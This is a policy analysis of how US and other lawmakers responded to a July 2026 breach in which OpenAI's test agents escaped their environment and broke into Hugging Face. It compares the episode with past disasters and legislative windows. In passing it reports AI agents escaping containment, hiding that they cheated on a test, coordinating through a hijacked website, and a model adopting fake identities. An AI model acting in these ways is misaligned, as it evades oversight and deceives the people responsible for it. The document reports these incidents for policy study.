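Whether the US passes a federal law seems to depend on the kind of harm. Sexual images and children's deaths led Congress, New York and California to pass laws. Worries about what powerful models might do led to state laws and voluntary federal arrangements, but no federal law before July 2026.

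One explanation is that these rules differ in whom they burden and whom they help. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, observes that a rule against future risks imposes paperwork and costs immediately but makes nobody's life visibly better in the near term. A rule against fake nudes helps people whom legislators have met. Hardly anyone will publicly oppose such a rule, whereas many respectable companies and researchers opposed SB 1047.

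Narrow rules are also easier to specify. A platform can tell whether it has removed a picture within 48 hours, but nobody has an equally simple test for whether a model is safe. Schiff suggests a similar pattern in earlier US policy documents, where concerns about privacy led to specific proposals more readily than concerns about inequality did. Schiff's preliminary explanation is that this may have been because officials believed privacy had technical fixes.

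The Trump administration also pushed in this direction. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to propose a federal law that would override many of them. The proposed law was to exempt state child-safety laws, but the order did not exempt them from court challenges. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

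The EU's rules for general-purpose models are the main counterexample. They are binding and general, and they passed without a single identifiable victim because a bill was already halfway through the process and the parties involved wanted to finish it. A legislature can therefore act without victims if it has another reason to. In Congress, supporters of general safety rules had neither victims nor another such reason.

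After an AI incident with identifiable victims, the most likely statute would ban or limit that specific harm. An advocate who wants a broader rule would have to attach it to the narrow one or put it in another bill, and the history of SB 243 suggests that broader provisions are cut first.

### Was the first window used too early?

Leicht argues that AI safety advocates wasted much of the window that ChatGPT opened. They asked for rules on models that could help with large cyberattacks or biological weapons, and on agents that could deceive or escape their users, before most of those abilities had appeared. To justify strict rules, they had to describe frightening scenarios, and politicians remembered the scenarios better than the caveats. When later evidence suggested that AI at the time added little to the danger of biological attack, the advocates lost credibility.

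The campaign also created an organised opposition. Leicht expected the critics of SB 1047 to return faster and better prepared for the next bill. In Europe, advocates who wanted rules for general-purpose models ended up defending the entire AI Act, including parts that were unpopular with industry and the right. Leicht thinks they should have focused on safety institutes, which attracted less resistance and could have built a reputation before the next window.

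Leicht wrote this in December 2024, and some later events count against the view. Within ten months, California passed a general safety law, SB 53, despite the opposition to SB 1047, and the new law probably owes much to the argument over the earlier bill. The missing technology also arrived quickly. By June 2026 the US government was restricting a model over its hacking abilities, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

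The AI Office began enforcing the EU's rules 17 days after Hugging Face disclosed a breach. If the EU had started work only after the breach and moved as fast as it did after ChatGPT, enforcement would have begun in March 2030. Even that date is optimistic, because the EU already had a bill in 2022. The Option Space adds that many current AI policies and international talks began in the period after ChatGPT. If so, that window was more productive than the paper's list of binding laws suggests.

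Leicht's case for institutions has held up better. Biden's executive order was revoked after the change of president, but the American AI safety institute survived with a new name and a narrower purpose. Leicht also concedes that the argument depends on AI's dangers growing gradually enough to give further warnings. If the first serious incident were a catastrophe, there would be no better moment to wait for.

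The two sides disagree more about when to force a vote than about drafting. Leicht objects that pushing strict, binding rules before people can see the danger does political damage. Writing a text, testing it with specialists and keeping it ready does far less, and SB 53 suggests that a modest version can pass without an incident.

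## What happened in the five months after the OpenAI and Hugging Face breach

By 5 December 2026, 142 days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, Congress had apparently passed no law in response. Members of both parties introduced bills within a week of the disclosure. By week eight, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, senators who could have brought a bill to a vote were negotiating. Their talks stalled before the end of September, though new proposals were still appearing in December.

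While OpenAI was testing its models, agents running on two of them left its closed environment and got into several outside systems, including Hugging Face's. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI admitted they were its own on 21 July.

### The first week

On the day of OpenAI's admission, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill to create a framework for testing the most advanced models before release. Two more bills followed in the House on 23 July, a week after the disclosure.

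Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or fully shut down a model. Companies would also have to report incidents and keep the evidence. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to shut down any system that seemed capable of "catastrophic harm", after consulting the heads of the Commerce Department and of US intelligence. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, points out that the Trump administration would make that decision. The administration had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, using an export law that may not cover chatbots, so the bill would have given a similar power a firmer legal basis.

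The other was the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the developer's size, including risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and license the auditors. The three main sets of rules would be due within 180 days, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Even if Congress had passed the bill the day it was introduced, companies might not have known the minimum requirements for their safety plans until January 2027.

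The FRONTIER Act was not written in response to the breach. Obernolte and Trahan had published a much longer draft on 4 June, six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and the July bill took the part of that draft that dealt with the most advanced models. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress on any subject. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for advanced AI so far, but thought its override of state laws made it harmful on balance.

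Bullock also says Washington's mood changed in April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. Officials who had dismissed national security risks from AI for months began to take them seriously. The breach came when a bill was nearly ready and some officials were already worried. That probably explains how quickly the FRONTIER Act appeared, but makes it hard to tell how much of the early response the breach caused.

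### The August recess

On the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, the House and Senate had 33 shared working days left in 2026, by Duball's count in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (2026). The Senate then recessed until 14 September, 60 days after the disclosure. It already had bills on cryptocurrency and college sports to consider when it returned, according to Semafor's *Republicans punt Trump’s difficult agenda to fall* (2026).

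Trahan, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas were among the members of Congress who asked for hearings on the breach, and 20 House members signed a letter asking Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings. A congressional aide told Irwin (2026) that the requests had disappeared "into the August recess void" (*Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). As of 4 September, Irwin could find no committee preparing a hearing.

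House leaders had also just cut two weeks from the calendar so that members could campaign. Irwin counted about eight weeks of meetings left for the Senate and six for the House. Only three of the Senate's weeks and one of the House's came before the election on 3 November. The other five weeks in each chamber fell in the lame-duck session, after the election but before the new members take their seats. Irwin expected the annual defense bill to take up most of that time.

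### Eight days in September

Irwin's article appeared on the same day as news of another OpenAI incident. In May, OpenAI's agents had broken into a German website and used it as a message board for each other. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had learned of this weeks earlier and kept quiet.

Outside researchers had also published their findings on the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. Sanders responded to her post and a similar one by calling for a pause on advanced AI. He and Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning an artificial mind smarter than any human, and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

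Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September in protest at how it and OpenAI were handling safety. Two days later Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the breach. Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press report, suggests that lawmakers were also reacting to Coxon's resignation.

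On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. The negotiators were Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and two Republicans: Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and John Thune, the majority leader. This bill differed from the July ones because Cruz could get it through committee and Thune could bring it to a vote. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reported that people who knew of the talks said Coxon's resignation was the main motive and the bill was the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the election.

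On 10 September the news site Semafor reported that a bill might be introduced within a week. By the next day the negotiators disagreed over how far the bill should go, as Gold reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). On 14 September Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, called a federal consensus "almost unimaginable this year". On 16 September Semafor reported that the window for Congress to act before the midterms was "essentially shut", though a few senators were still trying (Everett and Gold, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026).

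Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the coming six-week recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act before the recess.

### What the bills would have done

These were the main proposals by the middle of September:

| Proposal | Made public | Main sponsors | Main provisions |
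|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | 2025 | Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | The Energy Department tests advanced AI and assesses risks such as loss of control |
| Secure AI Development Act | 21 July 2026 | Warner (Democrat) | A framework for testing advanced models before release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July 2026 | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Developers keep a means of shutdown, and Homeland Security can order its use |
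| FRONTIER Act | 23 July 2026; longer draft 4 June | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Public safety plans, independent audits and incident reports; overrides state laws on AI development for three years |
| Superintelligence ban | Early September 2026 | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | A ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until a regulator sets rules |
| Senate draft | Press reports, September 2026 | Klobuchar (Democrat), Cruz and Thune (Republicans) | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models; overrides state AI laws |

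The duty of care in the Senate draft would legally require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking them. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators also wanted the government to have the power to stop unsafe models. Together, these measures would have gone further than the FRONTIER Act, which relies mostly on disclosure and audits.

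Some of this text predated the autumn's news. The Thune-Klobuchar bill built on legislation the two had got through committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Hawley and Blumenthal used the breach to revive a pending bill. They asked congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that swarms of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do, Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

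### Why no bill got through

President Trump openly opposed new rules. In mid-September he called fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax" and posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also argued that the government already had plenty of power over AI companies. If he had vetoed a bill, Congress would have needed a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

Johnson, who decides what the House votes on, said that AI companies "can self-regulate" and that a moratorium would cost the United States its lead over China. In the Senate, the Republican whip John Barrasso told reporters that the talks were not close to producing something that would get a vote. He also mentioned the short calendar and other priorities. Thune was more favourable but doubted that the bill would get "any traction". Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed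 AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, a week after Coxon's resignation.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans also needed Democratic votes. This made it especially difficult to pass preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. Many Republicans wanted a single national standard with a large role for industry. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed giving up state laws for a weak federal standard and wanted independent testing.

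A coalition of advocacy groups that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute took a similar position in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. Trump and many Republicans would probably have opposed a bill that met these demands, but a bill that Trump could sign would probably not have won enough Democratic votes to pass. The breach did not change that problem, and senators had only three weeks of meetings to solve it before the election.

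The AI companies were divided as well. OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate talks, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). Disagreements with Anthropic put an agreement on hold when Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill, according to Punchbowl News reporting relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026). Anthropic was known for supporting regulation, and the bill had seemed the most likely to pass.

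### The end of September

On 25 September, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) reported that lawmakers still agreed on little despite growing pressure. Four days later, the Senate talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the election, let alone pass one (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

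The month ended with a blocked bill and a voluntary accord. The accord suited Republicans such as Senator Thom Tillis, who had proposed that industry first work out how to regulate itself, and that Congress could later write some of the results into law. The groups behind ARI's letter had already objected to relying on voluntary commitments, because companies decide how much these cover. The accord could be a first draft of a later law, or it could let politicians feel that they had dealt with the problem, which is one reason Kingdon gives for policy windows closing.

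Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September, 76 days after the disclosure and less than four weeks after Irwin found no committee preparing one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that about 700 of the roughly 10,000 agents in OpenAI's test took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents also spent days trying to hide that they were cheating on the test, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

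Much of the hearing was about who should pay for such damage. Hawley favoured a simple rule that a company pays for what it breaks. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought that existing law might cover some cases, but that criminal statutes fit AI agents badly because they usually require proof of human intent. He urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents injure or kill people or damage critical infrastructure, which would make a company pay even if it had not been careless. Such a law would be narrower than the FRONTIER Act and probably easier to explain to voters.

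Senators also disagreed about China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, also worried about falling behind. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let AI agents run out of control. Because senators in both parties worried about China, a change of party control would not remove that concern.

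### October to December

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than before to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim thought the policy window "feels wide open" but that a weak law could close it. Semafor had called the window essentially shut a month earlier.

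The Congress elected on 3 November takes office on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then dies. The rail-safety bill that followed the East Palestine derailment died the same way. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills, but both chambers have to start again.

On 19 November, 18 weeks after the disclosure and 16 days after the election, House members Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents it as a broad safety law. A separate Senate bill from July has the same short title. By early December there were also a proposal called MONITOR and a revised FRONTIER Act.

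Most of the duties in the SAFE AI draft would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it on the last day of the current term, they would not apply until July 2028, almost two years after the breach. A delay like this gives companies time to prepare and regulators time to write rules, and it may make a bill easier to pass. It also gives opponents time to weaken the law before it applies. The EU, for example, had just postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems weeks before they were due to start.

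### States, courts, Europe and Britain

By late October, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on the most advanced models, covering transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. These laws are weak evidence of a response to the breach. California's and New York's date from 2025, and the Illinois legislature had probably passed its bill before July, since its regular session normally finishes at the end of May. The laws mattered to the federal debate because a preemption clause would override them.

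On 29 September a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the breach violated the state's computer-access law. The group did not ask for money, only for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the breach serious but the lawsuit "completely without merit". If the group won, the order would bind only OpenAI, but a court could issue it without a vote in Congress.

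The EU's AI Office began enforcing rules for general-purpose models in August, but the AI Act had set that date long before the breach. The rules mainly cover models that companies put on the European market, and one of the two models in the breach was an internal prototype, so it is uncertain how much the rules would have helped.

Britain's most visible contribution was a technical report by its AI Security Institute on a separate incident, in which an Anthropic model had taken on several fake identities. Irwin lists that incident among the events that added to the concern in September. The institute can investigate and publish, but it has no legal power to stop a company from running a model.

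### Did the window close in eight weeks?

On the simplest reading, the window lasted about eight weeks. Semafor's report of 16 September came 62 days after Hugging Face's disclosure and 57 days after OpenAI's admission. The talks stalled within two weeks of the report, the House left for the campaign, and no law followed.

This reading is right about the chance of passing a law before the election, but that deadline had little to do with the breach. Anyone could have predicted in June that Congress would do little between late September and early November of an election year. The same incident in January would have given supporters of a law much more time to pass it, so eight weeks is a poor estimate of how long politicians stay willing to act.

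It is also doubtful that the legislative window had been open for eight weeks, because it requires a bill whose sponsors can move it forward. The July bills had sponsors from both parties, but none had the support of the leaders who schedule votes. Only the bill that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating clearly met this condition, and their talks were first reported 56 days after the disclosure. By that standard, the window before the election opened at about the time it closed under the eight-week reading, and it lasted one to three weeks.

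### Did it ever close?

Others could argue that the window never closed, because the proposals in week 20 were stronger than those in the first week. The SAFE AI outline and the revised FRONTIER Act do show that members of both parties still thought the subject worth their time. Hashim's view in October that the window was wide open also supports this argument, as does the news that Senate negotiators had come close to a deal.

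The number of proposals grew more clearly than their strength did. The AI Kill Switch Act, which appeared in the first week, would have let the government shut down a model. The strictest proposal, the superintelligence ban, came in week seven. The September Senate draft combined a duty of care with a power to block models, while most of the SAFE AI draft would not apply for 18 months.

A growing number of proposals is also weak evidence of an open window, because members can introduce bills that have no chance of passing. Irwin said the bills of early September might signal enthusiasm but were "not going anywhere". A committee vote, a place in the defense bill or a promise of floor time would be better evidence. The hearing on 30 September is some evidence, because it took up a committee's time, but it committed nobody to a vote.

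### Or did something else drive the autumn?

A third possibility is that later events and the election mattered more than the breach. The timing in September supports this. On 4 September no committee was preparing a hearing. Within two days of Coxon's resignation, Hawley had opened an inquiry and news of the Senate talks had broken. People close to those talks said the resignation was the main motive for them. Solender likewise traced several new bipartisan efforts to the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with their fears.

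But the breach mattered too. Sanders and Casar announced their ban after reading about the investigation of the breach, and before Coxon resigned. Hawley's inquiry was about Hugging Face, and so was most of the hearing. ARI's letter gave both the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers as reasons to act. Coxon's warning might also have drawn far less attention without a recent case of AI agents escaping control, though nobody can test that.

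The election affected the response mainly by taking up time. There is little sign that voters forced lawmakers to act, since AI ranked well below the cost of living in polls. The election may also explain why new proposals appeared in November. Before the breach, Leicht had advised advocates in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* to prepare for a window that would open right after the midterms and last until the next primaries. If Leicht was right, some of the activity in November would have happened without the breach.

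The third reading fits the dates best, as long as it still gives the breach a role. The breach gave lawmakers a concrete example, and a series of later shocks gave them reasons to act on it, much as Kristin O'Donovan's work on accumulating experience would predict. Hugging Face's disclosure on its own led to bills and requests for hearings, but most of that activity died down within seven weeks.

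It is still too early to conclude that the breach won't lead to legislation. Of the 17 pairings of a past disaster with a law or treaty, 14 had also produced nothing by day 142, and ten of those 14 eventually did. The next Congress will be a better test of the competing interpretations. If leaders in both chambers take up one of the reintroduced bills early in 2027, the policy window will have outlasted the election. If they wait for another incident, September was probably the best chance the breach created.

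## What would lengthen or shorten the window after an AI incident

A planner can make a first estimate from how long attention took to halve and how long laws took to pass after past incidents, but then has to adjust it for the incident at hand. The best-supported adjustments are for political conditions: how much of the legislature's term is left, whether a must-pass bill is coming up, and whether the head of government opposes a law. The kind of harm seems to affect what sort of law passes more than how long the window stays open. Most adjustments rest on a handful of cases, so they can't be stated as exact numbers of weeks.

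### Who gets hurt

A higher death toll would probably not lengthen the window much, because in the air-crash data more deaths raised peak attention but did not slow its decline. Doubling the peak adds a few days at the early rate of decline, or three or four weeks if attention during the later, slower decline also doubles.

An incident that disrupts daily life can prompt government action even if nobody dies. In May 2021 criminals broke into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States, and the company shut the pipeline down. Drivers queued for petrol in several states. Five days after the shutdown, President Biden signed an order on cybersecurity, although officials had been drafting it since an earlier breach of government systems. In March 2022, 312 days after the shutdown, he signed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure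 to report serious hacks. Congress had attached it to a spending package.

Harm to children seems especially likely to lead to a law. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) quotes Gill Whitehead, a policy fellow at Oxford University, as saying that society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children". The American laws on companion chatbots and fake nudes support this.

Victims or their families can also lengthen the window by suing or speaking publicly, as Sewell Setzer's mother did. A lawsuit gives reporters a named family, a document to quote and a series of court dates. But coverage can end early if the company settles and the family agrees to stay silent.

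### Did the 2026 breach move few people because few people felt it?

Some people who work on AI policy think the July 2026 breach, in which one AI company's agents broke into another AI company, had little effect on the public because hardly anyone felt it. On this view, voters accept the burdens of a rule only once they have felt the problem, as they did with thalidomide. The same break-in at a hospital or an airport would have brought lawsuits, weeks of coverage and demands for much stricter rules.

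The damage was hard to notice. On 30 July, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* that the agents had reached four accounts. Polls also fit the argument. For its *Most Important Problem* series, Gallup (2026) asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Less than 0.5% named the advance of computers or technology in July, and 1% did in August and September. July is a reasonable baseline because Gallup finished that month's interviews two days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. The rise is too small to mean much, since 1% of the July sample would be 12 people, and 1% had also given that answer in April. Mentions of war in the Middle East rose from 3% to 7% over the same two months, so the survey can detect a shift in public concern.

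Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar result for AI's effect on daily life, with 53% of Americans expecting more harm than good in September, compared with 55% in March. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents, even though the breach involved agents acting on their own.

Annenberg's surveys showed that data centers, which people can see from the road, have provoked a stronger reaction. In the autumn, EconoTimes reported a poll in which 72% of respondents opposed an AI data center in their community.

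But this evidence is weaker than it looks. Gallup's question might have missed a harm that people felt. In January 2026, when the Grok images were in the news, less than 0.5% of Americans named technology, yet the EU banned such tools within about six months. The comparison is loose because the poll was American and the ban European, but it suggests that a law can pass without AI being near the top of the public's list of concerns.

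Other polls can't show whether opinion moved. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-September that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported in October that 64% of adults thought so. These were different polls of different groups, so the gap between them is not evidence of a rise.

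Felt harm seems neither necessary nor sufficient for an incident to lead to new laws. Sputnik hurt nobody, yet it led to two laws within a year. The East Palestine derailment forced people from their homes, but the rail-safety bill that followed did not pass.

The argument is probably right that an attack on a hospital would have drawn more attention, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why Congress passed nothing. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported compulsory safety standards even if these slowed AI development, so public indifference to regulation was clearly not the main obstacle. President Trump and Speaker Johnson opposed new rules, and the parties disagreed about state laws. If ordinary people feel the effects of an incident, a planner should expect a longer attention window, but a longer legislative window only if the leaders who schedule votes also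 respond.

### Who gets the blame

In the same month as the breach, a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota. Local people could feel the effects, but nobody had confirmed at the time that the attackers had used AI. An incident like this may open a window for cybersecurity rules but not for AI rules.

Attributing an incident late does little more to keep the window open than never attributing it. In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day and hit about a third of the trusts in England's National Health Service. The American and British governments formally blamed North Korea seven months later. Even if attention to WannaCry had faded only as fast as the slow part of hurricane attention, which has a half-life of 23 days, more than 99% of it would have gone by then.

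Responsibility for the Hugging Face breach was unusually clear, because OpenAI admitted it within five days. The argument then moved to what had gone wrong. Constantin reported researchers' view that the attack was noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable, which puts some of the blame on the defenders. In an October opinion piece, *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) argued that the agents had not really been "hacking" and that OpenAI had failed to restrict them properly. The piece fits poorly with Chris Painter's testimony that the agents spent days hiding their cheating. Still, each account suggests a different remedy: better security at the victim, stricter containment at the developer, or limits on the models themselves. Supporters of a law lose time if they first have to settle what went wrong.

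The difficulty with chatbots is proving that the conversations caused the harm. Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute told the conference Bracy covered that governments had needed whistleblowers and internal studies before they could act on social media. He expects chatbots to be harder because the conversations are usually one-to-one. But a chatbot leaves a transcript, which a family can take to court.

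Blaming a foreign state can lengthen the window for some measures and close it for others. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Congress funded more science and a space agency. If Americans blamed China for an AI attack, they might well want more AI for defence and fewer limits on American developers.

Chatham House compared the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19, and concluded that crises with contested origins and politicised experts are among the least likely to produce good governance. It adds that blaming particular actors lets governments avoid admitting a shared weakness. This seems right for treaties, but a single culprit can help a national law pass, as Enron did for Sarbanes-Oxley.

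### Pictures and ready-made fixes

Pictures probably lengthen the attention window, but the evidence is thin. Downs thought that issues fade when they stop being exciting to watch, and there was nothing to film in the Hugging Face breach. However, the Grok scandal led to a law even though the press could hardly print the images. The images themselves were the harm in that case, so it is weak evidence about how much dramatic footage matters.

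A known fix can lengthen the window if it requires a law, but it can shorten the window if companies or regulators can apply it themselves, because legislators then have less reason to act. After the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, only a law could make every drug company run safety tests, and Congress passed one. After Three Mile Island, American regulators largely fixed the problem themselves. WannaCry exploited a flaw that experts already knew about, and a researcher stopped it by registering a web address. Britain reorganised its own cyber defences, but Chatham House found that the attack produced very little international governance.

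### The political calendar

Bills in the US Congress die at the end of its two-year term, so the date of an incident can matter as much as its severity. Thirteen of the 17 pairings of a past disaster with a law or treaty involve Congress. They divide neatly by how much of the term was left when the event happened:

| Time left in the Congress | Cases | Law in the same Congress | Law in the next Congress | No law within 24 months |
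|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than a year | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Less than six months | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

In the five late cases, Congress either acted within three months or took nearly two years or more. There are only five cases, two of them come from Lehman's bankruptcy, and late events that led to nothing are probably missing from the list. But the gap makes sense, because sponsors who miss the end of a term have to start again with new committees and sometimes new leaders.

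The thalidomide story broke on 15 July 1962, with 172 days left in the Congress, and Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July 2026, with 171 days left. Both were midterm election years. Kefauver's drug bill still became law in 1962, so elections don't rule out a quick law, at least when a bill is as well prepared as his was.

Attention keeps fading during a recess, when nothing can pass. Over a five-week recess, attention with a 23-day half-life falls to about a third, and attention with a three-day half-life practically disappears. A recess soon after disclosure is therefore much worse than one several months later.

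The lame-duck session can help a bill pass because it often includes a large spending bill to which other bills can be attached. The aircraft certification act passed that way, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act nearly did.

An election can also change who schedules votes. Democrats won control of the Senate in November 2026, according to the projection in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026). Republicans will therefore no longer decide which bills reach the Senate floor from January, though Trump will still be able to veto bills that Congress passes. In the EU, the end of a term matters less because a new Parliament can take up unfinished laws.

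Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill is one of the most reliable ways to get it passed, as New York's companion-chatbot law and the EU's nudification ban showed. But leaders usually accept only narrow, uncontroversial additions, so a licensing system for advanced models would be hard to add to a defense bill.

### Competing crises and very large disasters

One crisis can draw much of the public's attention away from another. In early September 2001, 39% of Americans told Gallup that an economic problem was the country's most important. In October, after the September 11 attacks, 20% did. The figure did not return to its earlier level until February 2002, although the country was in recession. A war that started just after an AI incident could plausibly draw attention away from the incident for several months.

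A very large AI disaster could hinder work on preventing another one. Governments would spend the first weeks restoring power or treating the sick, and officials who might have drafted safety rules would be running the emergency response. Chatham House regards COVID-19 as a failure of this general kind. The pandemic caused more than 7 million officially counted deaths, yet it left little or no lasting international machinery against similar threats. People might also want more AI during the emergency, for example to design vaccines against an engineered virus.

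September 11 and the 2008 crisis suggest that an incident's size does not in itself delay legislation. Both led to sweeping laws within weeks, but those laws gave the government emergency powers or money. The main reform of banking rules after the 2008 crisis took 674 days. After a catastrophe, emergency powers are likely to come very quickly, and rules meant to prevent the next disaster much later.

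### Presidents, parties and money

A president who opposes a statute can reduce its window almost to nothing by threatening a veto. A president's support has a smaller effect, as President Biden's backing for the rail-safety bill showed. A willing president can also act alone within days, as in the June 2026 order against Anthropic, but an order or a voluntary accord may make Congress feel that somebody has already dealt with the problem.

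Windows tend to be shorter once the parties have taken sides, as they have on guns. In October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults and concluded that AI was not yet a polarized issue. In the later Rutgers figures, Republicans gained confidence in AI and Democrats lost it, which is an early sign of change. However, the Senate talks in September 2026 ran into a narrower dispute over state laws. A planner should therefore check whether the parties disagree about the specific measure, even if their voters feel much the same about AI.

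Industry spending probably shortens the window for measures that companies oppose, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the arguments it funds. Industry money also goes to both sides. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict state rules. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours regulation.

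### What happens afterwards

A second shock is the most powerful later event if it comes before the previous one's window closes, as WorldCom's fraud did. At the conference Bracy covered, Simon MacDougall of the data company ZoomInfo similarly said that the biggest event often isn't the one that leads to regulation, and that much depends on timing and how shocks combine.

Investigations that release their findings in stages produce a series of smaller shocks. After OpenAI's admission on 21 July, further details of the breach came out on 30 July and 6 August, when SiliconANGLE published *New details on OpenAI/Hugging Face attack emerge* (2026). Activity in Congress still died down in August, and some of the new details made the attack look less frightening. Staged findings probably lengthen the window only if they reveal something worse than people already knew, such as a cover-up or more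 victims.

Whistleblowers can have a larger effect because they can be interviewed and can provide evidence that outsiders lack. Jacob Coxon's resignation did more to start the Senate talks than seven weeks of technical news. However, renewed attention doesn't always lead to a law. Frances Haugen's leak of internal Facebook research in 2021 led to prominent hearings, but the children's online safety bill that the Senate passed in 2024 died in the House.

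Lawsuits last for years and can force companies to release internal documents, so they may bring an incident back into the news long after coverage has faded. They can also give legislators an excuse to wait for the courts.

### When small incidents repeat

Repeated incidents might keep a window open, or people might get used to them. The hurricane data are consistent with both possibilities. The research on US shootings is more helpful, because shootings kept causing surges of public activity over about a decade. People getting used to shootings therefore can't be the main reason federal gun law changed little.

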